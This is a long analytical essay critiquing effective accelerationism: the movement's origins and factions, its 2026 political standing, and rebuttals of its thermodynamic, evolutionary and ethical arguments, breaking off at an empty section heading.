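# Critiques of effective accelerationism: the main objections and the replies to them

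## What does effective accelerationism claim?

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want technology, and artificial intelligence above all, to develop as fast as possible, and they trust markets more than regulators to steer it. They expect faster progress to solve problems such as poverty and climate change. They call people who fear an AI catastrophe "doomers" and people who want to slow AI down "decels", short for decelerationists. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. Many effective altruists count advanced AI among the gravest dangers to humanity.

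The earliest known text is a May 2022 newsletter by four people identified only by their Twitter names: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. Beff Jezos announced the new philosophy on Twitter the same month. He later admitted that his post was a bit of a "shitpost", according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay by Nadia Asparouhova published in The New Atlantis in early 2024. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding a chip company, Extropic. Members call the movement leaderless, though Studio Dirt, a digital culture publication, described Verdon's account as its most recognisable voice.

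In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast Manifold, Verdon told the physicist Steve Hsu that he opened the account while at Google because he felt watched there, and chose the name so that people would think he worked at Amazon. He said that because Twitter's algorithm rewarded extremes, he took the position farthest from the prevailing worry about AI safety, regardless of his own opinion, and played what he called an "instrumental character". The tweets are therefore poor evidence of what the movement believes, and the written argument is a better guide.

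### The argument in six steps

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) give the main statement of effective accelerationism in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of bullet points dated 10 July that they say they put together quickly. The bullets are unnumbered and often repeat each other, but they reduce to six claims when sorted by which ideas depend on which.

1. Matter tends toward arrangements that capture free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. The two authors take this from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis about how matter organises itself under a steady supply of energy. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.

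2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are forms of this tendency. Organisms replicate because more copies consume more free energy. Intelligence works on a shorter timescale, by finding patterns that lead to resources. States and companies are "meta-organisms" made of many agents, and under capitalism they compete, so that resources flow to the ones with most use to civilisation. Capitalism is therefore itself "a form of intelligence".

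3. Variance and competition adapt better than central control. The support here is Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the authors state as follows: the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, or $d\bar{w}/dt \propto \mathrm{Var}(w)$. Anyone who suppresses variance slows adaptation. Regulators, they add, apply crude models to a chaotic system, receive information that has decayed on its way up the hierarchy, and leave the whole system exposed if somebody corrupts the top of it.

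4. We should follow this process, which the authors call the "will of the universe". They want to hasten its limit, the "technocapital singularity". (Technocapital is technology and capitalism seen as one self-reinforcing process.)

5. So people should accelerate AI and leave it largely unregulated. When a new technology appears, the market should find out what it is good for.

6. Intelligence need not stay biological. E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and to reach the stars, minds will have to move into other materials. Some of the founders call themselves post-humanists for this reason. They see no need to worry about intelligent machines without consciousness, because such "zombies" would lose out in evolution to conscious minds.

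Some of these claims can be rejected without rejecting the others, and much confusion in the debate comes from overlooking this. Steps 1 to 3 describe how the world works. Step 4 introduces the first "should", and nothing earlier in the *Notes* justifies it. Step 5 has two separate supports. One is the physics argument (steps 1, 2 and 4), and the other is the market argument in step 3, which an economist could accept without any interest in entropy. Refuting the thermodynamics therefore leaves the market argument intact. Step 3 is also a better argument for few rules than for speed, because the case for letting many firms experiment freely is not a reason for any of them to hurry. People can want lighter regulation of AI without accepting step 6, and many who do want it would be alarmed by that step.

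The founders measure progress along this path with the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the energy they use. In its usual form, a Type I civilisation commands the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation that of its star, and a Type III civilisation that of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later added a formula for intermediate values, $K = (\log_{10} P - 6)/10$, where $P$ is power in watts. Humanity uses roughly $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts, which gives about 0.73, and would need about 500 times as much to reach Type I. Verdon treats the scale as a guide to living. When Hsu asked him what an anxious young physicist should do, he advised working out which available action would do most to move civilisation up the scale.

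He is less settled on what the scale measures. In the same conversation, Verdon variously describes the goal as maximising the capture of free energy, the persistence of civilisation, or its total intelligence, which he calculates by multiplying its wattage by its intelligence per watt and calls "the ultimate good". He treats these as one goal, but one can increase without the others. A more efficient chip yields more intelligence from the same energy and leaves $K$ unchanged, and a civilisation that uses less energy might outlast one that uses more. An objection to treating energy as the highest good may therefore not apply to a defender who has switched to persistence.

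Effective accelerationism (e/acc) differs from both Nick Land's accelerationism and effective altruism. Land, the British philosopher behind most modern accelerationism, described capitalism in the 1990s as an autonomous force that would end in machines surpassing and eliminating humanity. The founders of e/acc credit him in a footnote for the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and Verdon still called himself "Landian" in that sense in 2026. But Land did not present the process as good for anybody, whereas they present it as the best outcome for conscious life, human or machine, and invite people to join in. Accelerationists disagree with effective altruists partly about what is good. Verdon says effective altruists want to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering, which he thinks leads to slot machines and TikTok. He sees pain and pleasure as only noisy signals of whether an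 organism will persist. He admits he does not know whether all effective altruists hold the view he describes. They do not, and the movement has no official theory of value. The more serious disagreement is about danger. Effective altruists who worry about AI want laboratories to proceed carefully, since an AI with the wrong goals could end humanity. Accelerationists mostly think that risk is negligible and instead fear a singleton, one agent or government powerful enough to control the whole world.

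### Three groups under one label

Verdon, bayeslord and a small circle around them hold all six claims, but few of the other people who have put "e/acc" in their online profiles do. The objections to e/acc's physics, to its step from fact to value and to its view of humanity's future apply to hardly anyone outside this group. The objection to its fatalism also applies mostly to them. Verdon told Hsu that nobody can stop progress, and that people can only choose not to cause needless suffering on the way. The founders do not oppose work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, or what is good, although this is a common charge against them. The New Atlantis reported that bayeslord called such work valuable and complained about tweets that claimed otherwise. The founders do reject fear as the main guide to policy.

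A second and much richer group consists of investors and company founders who want deregulation. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Garry Tan, president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, both adopted the label, and Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023 is the group's best-known text. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to American AI politics, describes their political programme and classes them as "Tech Right". They believe that AI will bring abundance, that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws. These beliefs depend on step 3, step 5 and some estimate of the harm done by delay, not on a theorem about entropy, so the objections that matter are about markets, speed and the investors' own interests. Their version of the claim that resistance is futile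 is that China will build whatever America does not.

The third group simply likes technology. The New Atlantis noted that e/acc caught on with many technologists who have nothing to do with AI and were tired of a decade of hostility toward their industry. The group has little doctrine beyond advice like one anonymous poster's "Do something hard." An informal Twitter poll of self-described accelerationists split roughly evenly between left and right. Hardly any of the objections in the literature apply to this group, whose members could drop the label without giving up any of their beliefs. They are open to criticism, though, if they slide from "technology has been good" to "caution about any technology is bad", or if they lend their numbers to the movement's habit of mocking its opponents.

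Some people belong to more than one of these groups, which makes the movement hard to argue with. Verdon belongs to the first and, as the head of a chip company, to the second. Tan, an investor, describes himself as a member of the third. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a post by a blogger from the older accelerationist scene, reproduces a tweet in which Tan insists that "technological optimism is at the core of e/acc", that the movement is nonpartisan and that its aim is human abundance. This is surely what Tan believes, but it leaves out most of the *Notes*, including the part where humans become optional.

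### Where the movement stands in late 2026

In an interview recorded for the documentary *Machine God* and released by Hsu in July 2026, Verdon said of the fight against over-regulation of AI, "And we won, right? At least for now." He called the Trump administration's AI policy good so far, but added that the trend might be reversing.

He said he used to want pure decentralisation but now thought some balance was important. He argued that because little information reaches the top of a hierarchy, the top should exert only a little control. His model was the Federal Reserve, which makes one broad choice and leaves the rest to companies. "Maybe we can have some regulation for AI," he said, but he thought no current proposal had the right scope and that it was best to have none "until we figure out" how the technology works. Most of his critics also start from not knowing how it works, but they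 draw the opposite conclusion. The danger he stressed most was a large gap in AI capability between one company or country and the rest. His remedies were open source, a "Second Amendment" for computing power, and a separation between governments and AI laboratories. This is still step 3, but the argument is now about who holds power, and one can accept it without wanting to accelerate anything.

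News from the following months supports half of his boast. In September, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described an "accelerationist AI doctrine" in the White House. Its main architect was David Sacks, a technology investor and podcast host who spent a year as the president's AI adviser and now co-chairs his science council, where Andreessen also sits. The doctrine called for moving fast, removing regulation and treating China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the threat. That month, Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax", to loud approval from an audience at the podcast's conference. His officials also attacked effective altruism by name. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were casting its adherents as the enemy. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*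 (Forlini, 2026), critics called the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

The label's old rivalry had reached the federal government, but the ideas that came with it were the investors'. Rivalry with China plays no part in the *Notes*, and a White House that sets an industry's direction fits poorly with effective accelerationism's distrust of all top-down control.

The alliance was not smooth either. In May the White House, worried by the capabilities of Anthropic's AI model Mythos, considered oversight of frontier models before their release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that a 90-day review was far too long, and according to Basu the president weakened the plan. But by late June, executives who had backed deregulation were calling Trump's ad hoc crackdown on AI worse than anything his predecessor had proposed, according to Politico reporting cited in Constantin's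 *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026). Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) concluded that the investors had wanted access and power all along.

Accelerationists had more trouble with voters. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused political committees in the midterm elections of November 2026, of which $27.9 million came from the Tech Right and $44.4 million from committees that favour safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds. All eleven candidates whom the populist committees targeted lost. Of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 went against the industry, and 56 per cent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reads the result as proof that voters "hate unchecked AI", but concedes that the economy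 and anger about corruption also decided votes. Those other causes make the result weaker evidence of opposition to AI, as does the fact that fights over local data centres are often about electricity bills and noise. Even so, at the end of 2026 the president is friendly to accelerationism but the public is not, and the party that won Congress has no obligation to it.

### Who the critics are

The most persistent critics come from AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the opponent accelerationists most like to argue with, and Connor Leahy has debated Verdon at length. Both agree with the movement's founders that AI will change everything, but dispute that speed and competition will make that change go well.

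Critics of the technology industry tend to see e/acc and effective altruism as related. Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of seven futurist ideologies, including effective altruism, and Torres regards e/acc as an offshoot of TESCREAL. Molly White argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that both movements give only "a thin philosophical veneer" to Silicon Valley's usual impulses. This criticism is mainly about motive, so it applies to the investors and can leave the arguments unanswered.

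Some optimists also object to e/acc. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares much of Verdon's dislike of concentrated power but wants to speed up defensive and decentralising technologies ahead of others, a programme he calls d/acc. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a podcast episode from a16z, the firm Andreessen co-founded, he and Verdon debated whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned against a "move fast and break things" approach to AI. Older accelerationists also object to e/acc, which Xenogothic insultingly calls a "centrist accelerationism".

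## Does thermodynamics support e/acc?

The first three steps of the founders' argument are scientific claims, so whether they are true doesn't depend on anyone's politics. The central one is step 1, which says that the universe "exponentially favors" the capture of free energy. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord derive it from what they call the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". That name combines two results from the late 1990s, by the physicists Chris Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, with an older one about systems close to equilibrium. The exponential in step 1 refers to the one in Crooks's theorem.

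The founders still make the thermodynamic argument. Verdon's 2026 interview with Hsu includes a chapter of more than twenty minutes on the "EAC Physics Framework", and when he debated Buterin on the a16z crypto show the same year, thermodynamics was the first topic after the opening. Critics charge that he and his co-authors use a theorem to lend authority to a conclusion that does not follow from it. The charge is mostly right, although their sentence is true on one reading.

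### A process and its reverse

Picture an experimenter who pulls open a folded molecule of RNA, then runs the same motion backwards and lets it fold up again. Water molecules knock the RNA about, so every pull takes a slightly different amount of work. Crooks proved in 1999 that

$$\frac{P_F(W)}{P_R(-W)} = \exp\left(\frac{W-\Delta F}{kT}\right)$$

- $W$ is the work the experimenter does on the molecule in one pull.
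- $P_F(W)$ is the probability that a forward run, starting from equilibrium, takes that much work.
- $P_R(-W)$ is the probability that a reverse run, also starting from equilibrium, gives the same amount back.
- $\Delta F$ is the difference in free energy between the folded and the open molecule. It is the part of the work that the experimenter could in principle recover.
- $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the absolute temperature of the surroundings. Their product $kT$ is roughly the energy of one molecule's thermal jostling, about $4 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature.

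The difference $W - \Delta F$ is the work lost as heat, which physicists call dissipation. If a run dissipates 10 $kT$, the right-hand side is $e^{10}$, so the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. At 20 $kT$, roughly what a cell gets from one molecule of its fuel, ATP, the ratio is about 485 million. At zero dissipation the ratio is 1, so the process and its reverse are equally likely.

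Both probabilities belong to the same process, run forwards and backwards, but the founders need to compare two different futures. Suppose a molecule can change into form A, dissipating 10 $kT$, or into form B, dissipating 20 $kT$. In the next hour, it has a 50 per cent chance of becoming A and a one-in-a-million chance of becoming B. By Crooks's theorem, the chance of the reverse is about 2 in 100,000 for A and 2 in a million billion for B. These numbers are all consistent with the theorem, yet B is 500,000 times less likely than A, even though it dissipates twice as much.

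When a reaction that thermodynamics favours doesn't happen, the reason is usually an energy barrier. The paper in a library would release a great deal of energy if it burned, but it sits on the shelves for centuries because nothing supplies the energy needed to ignite it. Chemists therefore distinguish thermodynamics, which determines the direction of a reaction, from kinetics, which determines its speed. This distinction is a problem for e/acc because its whole programme is about speed, which thermodynamics doesn't determine.

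The problem gets worse at larger scales. A person sitting still gives off about 100 watts, or some $2 \times 10^{22}$ $kT$ every second. Any future with people in it is therefore extremely irreversible, whether its economy is heavily regulated or free. The exponential is enormous in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

### Ranking rival futures

Jeremy England's group did derive an equation that ranks outcomes. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered a system that starts in state I, feels some outside force that varies over time, and could end up in state II or state III. They divided one Crooks-type relation by another and, after some simplifying assumptions, got

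$$\ln\frac{P(\mathrm{I}\to\mathrm{II})}{P(\mathrm{I}\to\mathrm{III})} = \Delta\ln\Omega + \ln\frac{P(\mathrm{II}\to\mathrm{I})}{P(\mathrm{III}\to\mathrm{I})} + \Delta\Psi - \Delta\Phi$$

Each $\Delta$ means the value for II minus the value for III. $\Omega$ counts the microscopic arrangements that make up an outcome, so disordered outcomes have an advantage. The second term compares the chances of returning to the start when the force is run in reverse, and it reflects the height of the barriers. $\Psi$ is the average heat dissipated on the way, in units of $kT$, and $\Phi$ corrects for how much that heat varies from run to run.

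If A and B are equally disordered and the heat never varies, the barrier term favours A by 23 and the dissipation term favours B by 10. The net effect favours A by about 13, which again gives the factor of 500,000.

The founders' sentence is true when the other terms cancel. Perunov and his co-authors built a toy model where this happens. A particle sits in the middle of three states in a row, and an oscillating force acts on the left-hand state and its barrier. At the best moment in the cycle, a hop to the left dissipates extra heat, and each additional $kT$ of that heat multiplies the odds of going left by $e$. If the extra heat were 10 $kT$, the odds of going left rather than right would be the same 22,000 to one, this time between two competing outcomes. In this setting, then, greater dissipation makes an outcome exponentially more likely. But the modellers had to choose the energies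 carefully to keep the chance of return equal on both sides, and they call this a contrivance. Extending the result to the futures of civilisation would require some reason to think the barriers cancel there too, and the *Notes* offer none.

The equation favours reliable dissipation during a change to a new state, rather than heat as such. Perunov and colleagues write that maximising average dissipation alone "is not predicted to correspond to a likely outcome". Much of the heat in such a system comes from cycling through the same states, which raises $\Psi$ and $\Phi$ together, so the two increases cancel.

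England (2015), in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, named the idea and described a simple mechanism for it. Energy from outside pushes a clump of matter over a barrier it could not cross through random thermal motion alone. If the clump then loses that energy as heat, it cannot use it to cross back. Over time, the clump accumulates changes that happened when it was unusually good at absorbing energy, and it comes to look adapted to its surroundings.

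A key assumption in this argument is that a vast range of states are equally easy to reach. England called this a speculative hypothesis that needed testing. He cited encouraging but small-scale evidence. In one experiment, forty metal beads in oil, under a high voltage, arranged themselves into branches that dissipated energy faster. In another, silver nanoparticles under a laser clumped into shapes whose response had shifted towards the laser's wavelength. The *Notes* present England's work as a settled account of how life began.

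England also put limits on his hypothesis that rule out the founders' reading. A structure that has absorbed energy need not go on absorbing it. A glass can absorb energy very well until it breaks, and he wrote that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". He concluded that nobody can assume in general that dissipation rises over time, and that close to equilibrium his hypothesis is compatible with the opposite, a steady state that produces as little entropy as it can.

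### Why living things replicate

The founders' thermodynamic explanation of reproduction probably goes back to an earlier paper. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived a lower limit on the heat that a replicator must give off when it makes one copy of itself:

$$\frac{q}{kT} + \Delta s_{\text{int}} \geq \ln\frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here $q$ is the heat, $\Delta s_{\text{int}}$ the change in the system's internal entropy in units of $k$, $g$ the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and $\delta$ the rate at which a copy turns back into the ingredients it came from. The larger $g$ is relative to $\delta$, the more heat the copying must produce.

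England applied this to an RNA molecule that researchers had evolved in the laboratory to double its numbers in about an hour. A bond in RNA has a half-life in water of about four years, or roughly 35,000 hours. The natural logarithm of 35,000 is about 10.5, which gives a minimum heat release of about 6.5 kilocalories per mole (England gives 7). The measured heat release is around 10, which is close to the minimum. A bond in DNA lasts some 30 million years, so the same calculation gives a minimum of 16. That is more than the reaction can supply, so DNA could not copy itself this way at this speed.

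England's inequality sets the minimum heat a replicator must produce, but it doesn't imply that replicators tend to produce more than that. England was impressed by how efficient the bacterium *E. coli* is. He estimated that it must release at least 42 $kT$ of heat for each of the bonds that hold its proteins together, compared with about 220 $kT$ actually released, which is less than six times the minimum.

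One line of the paper does support accelerationists. If two replicators are alike in everything else, the one that gives off more heat has a higher maximum growth rate, and that maximum rises exponentially with the heat. Actual growth can be much slower than the maximum. England noted that thermodynamics might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while giving off the same heat, and that the slow steps in its chemistry probably hold it back. He also pointed out that being less durable raises the maximum. A replicator built from parts that wear out sooner needs to give off less heat for each copy, so in the right circumstances the fragility of RNA could be an advantage over DNA. The same inequality would therefore support a civilisation that falls apart sooner just as well as one that gives off more heat, but nobody in e/acc argues for the former.

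Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, questions even the minimum, arguing that England's inequality does not connect heat with growth in the way most readers suppose. If a molecule copies itself by meeting raw material, the exact reverse requires two copies to meet, which happens at a rate proportional to the square of their number. Decay by true reversal therefore cannot have the fixed rate per copy, $\delta$, that England's population model assumes.

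Real replicators do decay at a steady rate, but their decay leaves different products than reversing the copying would. England's four-year figure for RNA, for example, is the time water takes to break the bond, which is a separate reaction. True reversal can strip off a nucleotide in about a minute when one by-product is highly concentrated, so it is not always the slower reaction. For *E. coli*, Kolchinsky puts the observed death rate, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into the formula and gets a minimum of 7.6 $kT$ for making a whole bacterium. England estimates the entropy produced at about 330 billion in the same units, so the inequality holds but is too weak to rule out anything that anyone would have expected.

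Kolchinsky uses the same theoretical framework as England and accepts Crooks's theorem, but he disputes the inference from the thermodynamics of a reaction to the growth of a population. E/acc's argument depends on that inference to get from physics to evolution, let alone to capitalism.

### Does more dissipation make life work better?

The founders might make a looser claim that, whatever the equations show for single molecules, living systems do better the more free energy they use. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, tested this on three models from biology. One was of kinesin, a protein that runs on ATP and hauls cargo along the fibres inside cells. With values fitted to experiments, as the ATP concentration rose from 1 to 10 millimolar, efficiency peaked at about 3.5 and then fell, while dissipation kept rising. A standard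 model of a chemical clock ticked most regularly at an intermediate rate of dissipation. In a model of how cells adjust to a constant stimulus, they found no general relationship between efficiency and dissipation.

Their reason is that dissipation only partly determines how a system behaves away from equilibrium. Its behavior also depends on how easily it moves back and forth between any two states, which cannot be determined from the entropy of a single jump. In their simplest example, a particle hops left or right among obstacles while being pushed to the right. With certain obstacles, a harder push produces more entropy, up to a limit, while the particle's net progress dwindles to nothing.

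Baiesi and Maes looked for counterexamples, so they show only that the claim is not always true. It may still often be true. They also measured efficiency, regularity and precision, whereas the founders care about the total amount of energy captured. The founders' view is closer to a respectable hypothesis in ecology, the maximum power principle, associated with the American ecologist Howard Odum. It holds that natural selection should favour systems that increase their overall flow of energy. However, it concerns competition between ecosystems and organisms, and does not follow from Crooks's theorem. *The thermodynamic efficiency of coupled chaotic dissipative structures* (2026) compares the principle with results from a model waterwheel that becomes chaotic when driven hard. The wheel's efficiency tends to rise as the driving increases, but drops abruptly at the critical points where the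 motion becomes chaotic. A waterwheel is no better a model of civilisation than a molecule is, but any analogy drawn from it would have to include the sudden drops as well as the rise.

### What follows from Fisher's theorem?

Step 3, the case for variance, rests on biology. Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. In the simplest case, with types that breed true and keep the same fitness, the change in average fitness over one generation is

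$$\Delta\bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $w$ is fitness, meaning the average number of offspring, and $\bar{w}$ is its mean across the population. Take a population in which half have a fitness of 1.0 and half 1.2. The mean is 1.1. Each half lies 0.1 away from it, so the variance is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and the mean rises by $0.01/1.1$, or about 0.009, in one generation. It rises because the fitter half has left more descendants and now makes up 54.5 per cent of the population. Had everyone been the same, the rise would have been zero. The founders are right about that much: selection can do nothing with a population of identical members.

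They are wrong to treat variance as something to increase. After 25 generations the fitter type makes up about 99 per cent of this population, the mean is just under 1.2 and the variance has almost gone, because selection uses it up. If everyone instead starts at 1.2 and half are then turned into the 1.0 type, the variance rises but the mean falls at once to 1.1. It then begins to climb back towards 1.2, by 0.009 in the first generation. Fisher's theorem holds at every step, yet adding variance has only lowered mean fitness. More variance helps only if some of the new variants are better than the existing ones, and the theorem has no bearing on whether they will be.

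Fisher was also more careful about what kind of variance counts. He meant the part of it that parents pass on to their offspring, known as additive genetic variance. A company that got rich by luck has nothing to pass on, however far it stands above the average. In the early 1970s George Price found a more general equation that applies to anything with copies, firms and technologies included:

$$\Delta\bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta w)}{\bar{w}}$$

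$\mathrm{E}$ is the average over the original population, and $\Delta w$ is the difference in fitness between an original and its copies. The second term covers poor copying and any worsening of the environment, such as the arrival of stronger rivals. If every type in the example loses 0.01 of its fitness per generation for these reasons, the loss outweighs the gain of 0.009 and the average falls, even though selection works perfectly throughout. The *Notes* apply the first term and leave out the second, and they estimate neither for institutions or technologies.

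In Fisher's theorem, fitness is a count of descendants. The nearest equivalent for a technology is how fast it spreads, and by that measure spam was highly successful. The theorem also assumes that the population survives its failed variants, which is the point in dispute in arguments about open competition in AI.

The economic case for experiment depends on how much a failure costs and who bears that cost, not on Fisher. The *Notes* would have been stronger if they had argued on that basis.

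### Two meanings of free energy

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston's "free energy principle" uses "free energy" to mean a different quantity from the one in step 1, though the principle might seem to connect steps 1 and 2 because it relates free energy to intelligence. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing Friston in *Karl Friston on Brains, Predictions, and Free Energy*, an episode of the Preposterous Universe podcast, summarised the principle as the idea that brains model the world to minimise surprise.

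In thermodynamics, free energy at constant temperature and volume is $F = U - TS$, where $U$ is a system's internal energy and $S$ its entropy. Its unit is the joule, and it can drive an engine. Friston's version is

$$F = \mathrm{E}_{q}\left[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)\right]$$

Here $o$ is what the senses deliver, and $s$ is the hidden causes in the world. $p$ is the brain's model of how the two are related, $q$ is its current guess about the causes, and $\mathrm{E}_q$ is the average over $q$. $F$ can never be lower than the surprise, $-\ln p(o)$, so a brain that lowers $F$ is improving its guesses or arranging to meet fewer surprises. If the model gave an observation a probability of one in eight, the surprise is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, which is a pure number and not an amount of physical energy.

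Both quantities are called free energy because their formulas have the same form, an energy-like term minus an entropy, but one can change without the other. A power station takes in an enormous amount of thermodynamic free energy without predicting anything, and an animal can get better at anticipating its surroundings without eating more. Friston's organisms also keep their free energy low, whereas the founders want civilisation to capture as much thermodynamic free energy as possible.

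Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat. But this is a lower limit, like England's, and it gives a mind no reason to seek more energy than its thinking requires.

Friston's free energy principle would give Verdon some support for the view that intelligence consists in prediction, but none for the view that it exists to consume energy. Friston presents the principle as a method and compares it to Hamilton's principle of least action in mechanics, so on its own it does not predict which organisms or societies will win. The theory is also disputed. Kathryn Nave argues in *A Drive to Survive* (2025) that it is inadequate for explaining living organisms at all.

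### What physics does constrain

Verdon is right that life and civilisation need energy to persist. Living things maintain themselves by taking in free energy and giving off heat, and they die when they can't. A civilisation needs energy to repair its roads and keep its records, and would probably need much more to leave the planet. Competition may well favour those who find and use energy effectively, as Odum thought. An accelerationist who claimed only this would have a well-supported position, and could fairly object to any plan for the future that ignored energy.

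But these constraints rule out very little that is in dispute. A civilisation can't maintain itself without using energy, but it can still license its AI laboratories or take twenty years over a technology that it could have rushed out in five. The constraints also don't make Verdon's several goals equivalent. A diamond can persist for a billion years while dissipating almost no energy, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, yet contains no life.

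It would be harsh to judge a hasty list of bullet points by the standard of a physics journal, and Verdon has said that formal papers are coming. To rescue step 1, such a paper would have to define the rival futures precisely enough to give them probabilities. It would also have to estimate the energy each future would dissipate and the barriers to reaching it, and show that the barriers don't determine which future is most likely. England's group needed a somewhat contrived setup to do this for a particle with three states, and nobody knows how to do it for an economy. Even success would only produce a forecast of what is likely, which is not in itself a reason to want it.

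## Does e/acc commit the naturalistic fallacy?

Even if Verdon published the paper and it convinced physicists that the futures in which civilisation captures the most free energy are the most likely, step 4 of the founders' argument, the instruction to follow the "will of the universe", would still need a defence.

Critics usually call this the naturalistic fallacy, but people use that name for three separate mistakes. The founders could fix one of them by adding one sentence.

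### Three mistakes with one name

David Hume, the Scottish philosopher, complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals begin with sentences about what is the case and then switch, without warning, to sentences about what ought to be. None of them explained how the new kind of sentence could follow from the old. Philosophers call this the is–ought gap, and it is a point about logic: a conclusion can't contain an "ought" that appears nowhere in the premises. Stripped down, the founders' argument goes:

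1. The universe favours futures that capture more free energy.
2. So people should help to bring those futures about.

The conclusion doesn't follow. It would if the founders added that people should help to bring about whatever the universe favours. Hume's objection therefore applies to the *Notes*, but it is fairly minor, because the founders could state that assumption and keep the rest of their argument.

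Some philosophers think facts can produce obligations. In 1964 John Searle argued that if Jones says he promises to pay Smith five dollars, then Jones ought to pay. If the argument works, it is because promising is a practice whose rules Jones has accepted, and people have made no such promise to the universe.

G. E. Moore coined the term "naturalistic fallacy" in *Principia Ethica* (1903) for a narrower mistake, defining "good" as a natural property such as being pleasant or being more evolved. He tested such definitions with the "open question". If "good" meant "captures free energy", asking whether a thing that captures free energy is good would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, but it is a reasonable question. The test applies to Verdon's claims to Hsu that e/acc is a framework built up from physics for describing what is good and moral, and that intelligence, knowledge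 and free-energy capture are good things that "pop out" of one metric.

Hsu then illustrated this metric by imagining aliens who visit our part of the galaxy and are impressed to find that its inhabitants now capture half the energy of their sun. Verdon agreed that this was what accelerationists want. However, the aliens could measure this power without knowing whether it was running hospitals or labour camps, so they could not tell from Verdon's measure of progress alone whether the civilization was good.

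The appeal to nature, the crudest of the three mistakes, infers that something is good because it is natural. Verdon comes close to making it when he discusses long life. He says he favours longevity, but he answers people who want to be immortal by saying that we would already be immortal if that were "evolutionarily optimal". The same reasoning would count against correcting poor eyesight with glasses. His next argument is better because it does not depend on what evolution happened to produce. He says that a world in which nobody ever changes might adapt badly.

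### Spencer's version and Huxley's reply

Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", made much the same argument in Victorian England. Like e/acc's proponents, he started from physics, deriving evolution from a principle he called the persistence of force, roughly the conservation of energy. He applied it to stars, animals and industrial societies. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he ranked conduct by how evolved it was, with the most evolved conduct producing the greatest total of life in oneself, one's children and everybody else. He opposed state relief for the poor and most regulation of trade because he thought they interfered with a process that was improving mankind.

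Moore discussed Spencer at length and complained that Spencer never made clear whether "more evolved" meant better or was only a sign of it. But Spencer also held that life is worth having only if it brings more agreeable feeling than disagreeable, and this second standard let him explain why more life would be good. Verdon rejects that standard, so his theory keeps Spencer's structure but lacks the part that connected it to something people care about.

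The best-known reply came from T. H. Huxley, the biologist who had been Darwin's most combative defender and was an old friend of Spencer's. In *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893, he accepted that our moral feelings had evolved but pointed out that our immoral ones had too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". He also thought the word "fittest" had misled people because it sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic algae that turn snow red. He concluded that a society makes moral progress by combating what he called the cosmic process, not by imitating it or running away from it.

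An accelerationist can answer that human beings are part of the cosmos, so whatever they do is part of the cosmic process too. Huxley admitted this, and it strengthens his objection. If philanthropy and theft, or regulation and deregulation, are all part of the cosmic process, then being part of it is no reason to choose one over the other. The weak point in Huxley's position is that he didn't explain where the standards for judging nature come from. He also compared civilisation to a walled garden that people must constantly maintain, and accelerationists could fairly claim to be good gardeners. When Verdon tells Hsu that an advanced civilisation could protect itself from asteroids, he is proposing to combat the cosmic process, which Huxley would have approved of.

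### The doctor and the virus

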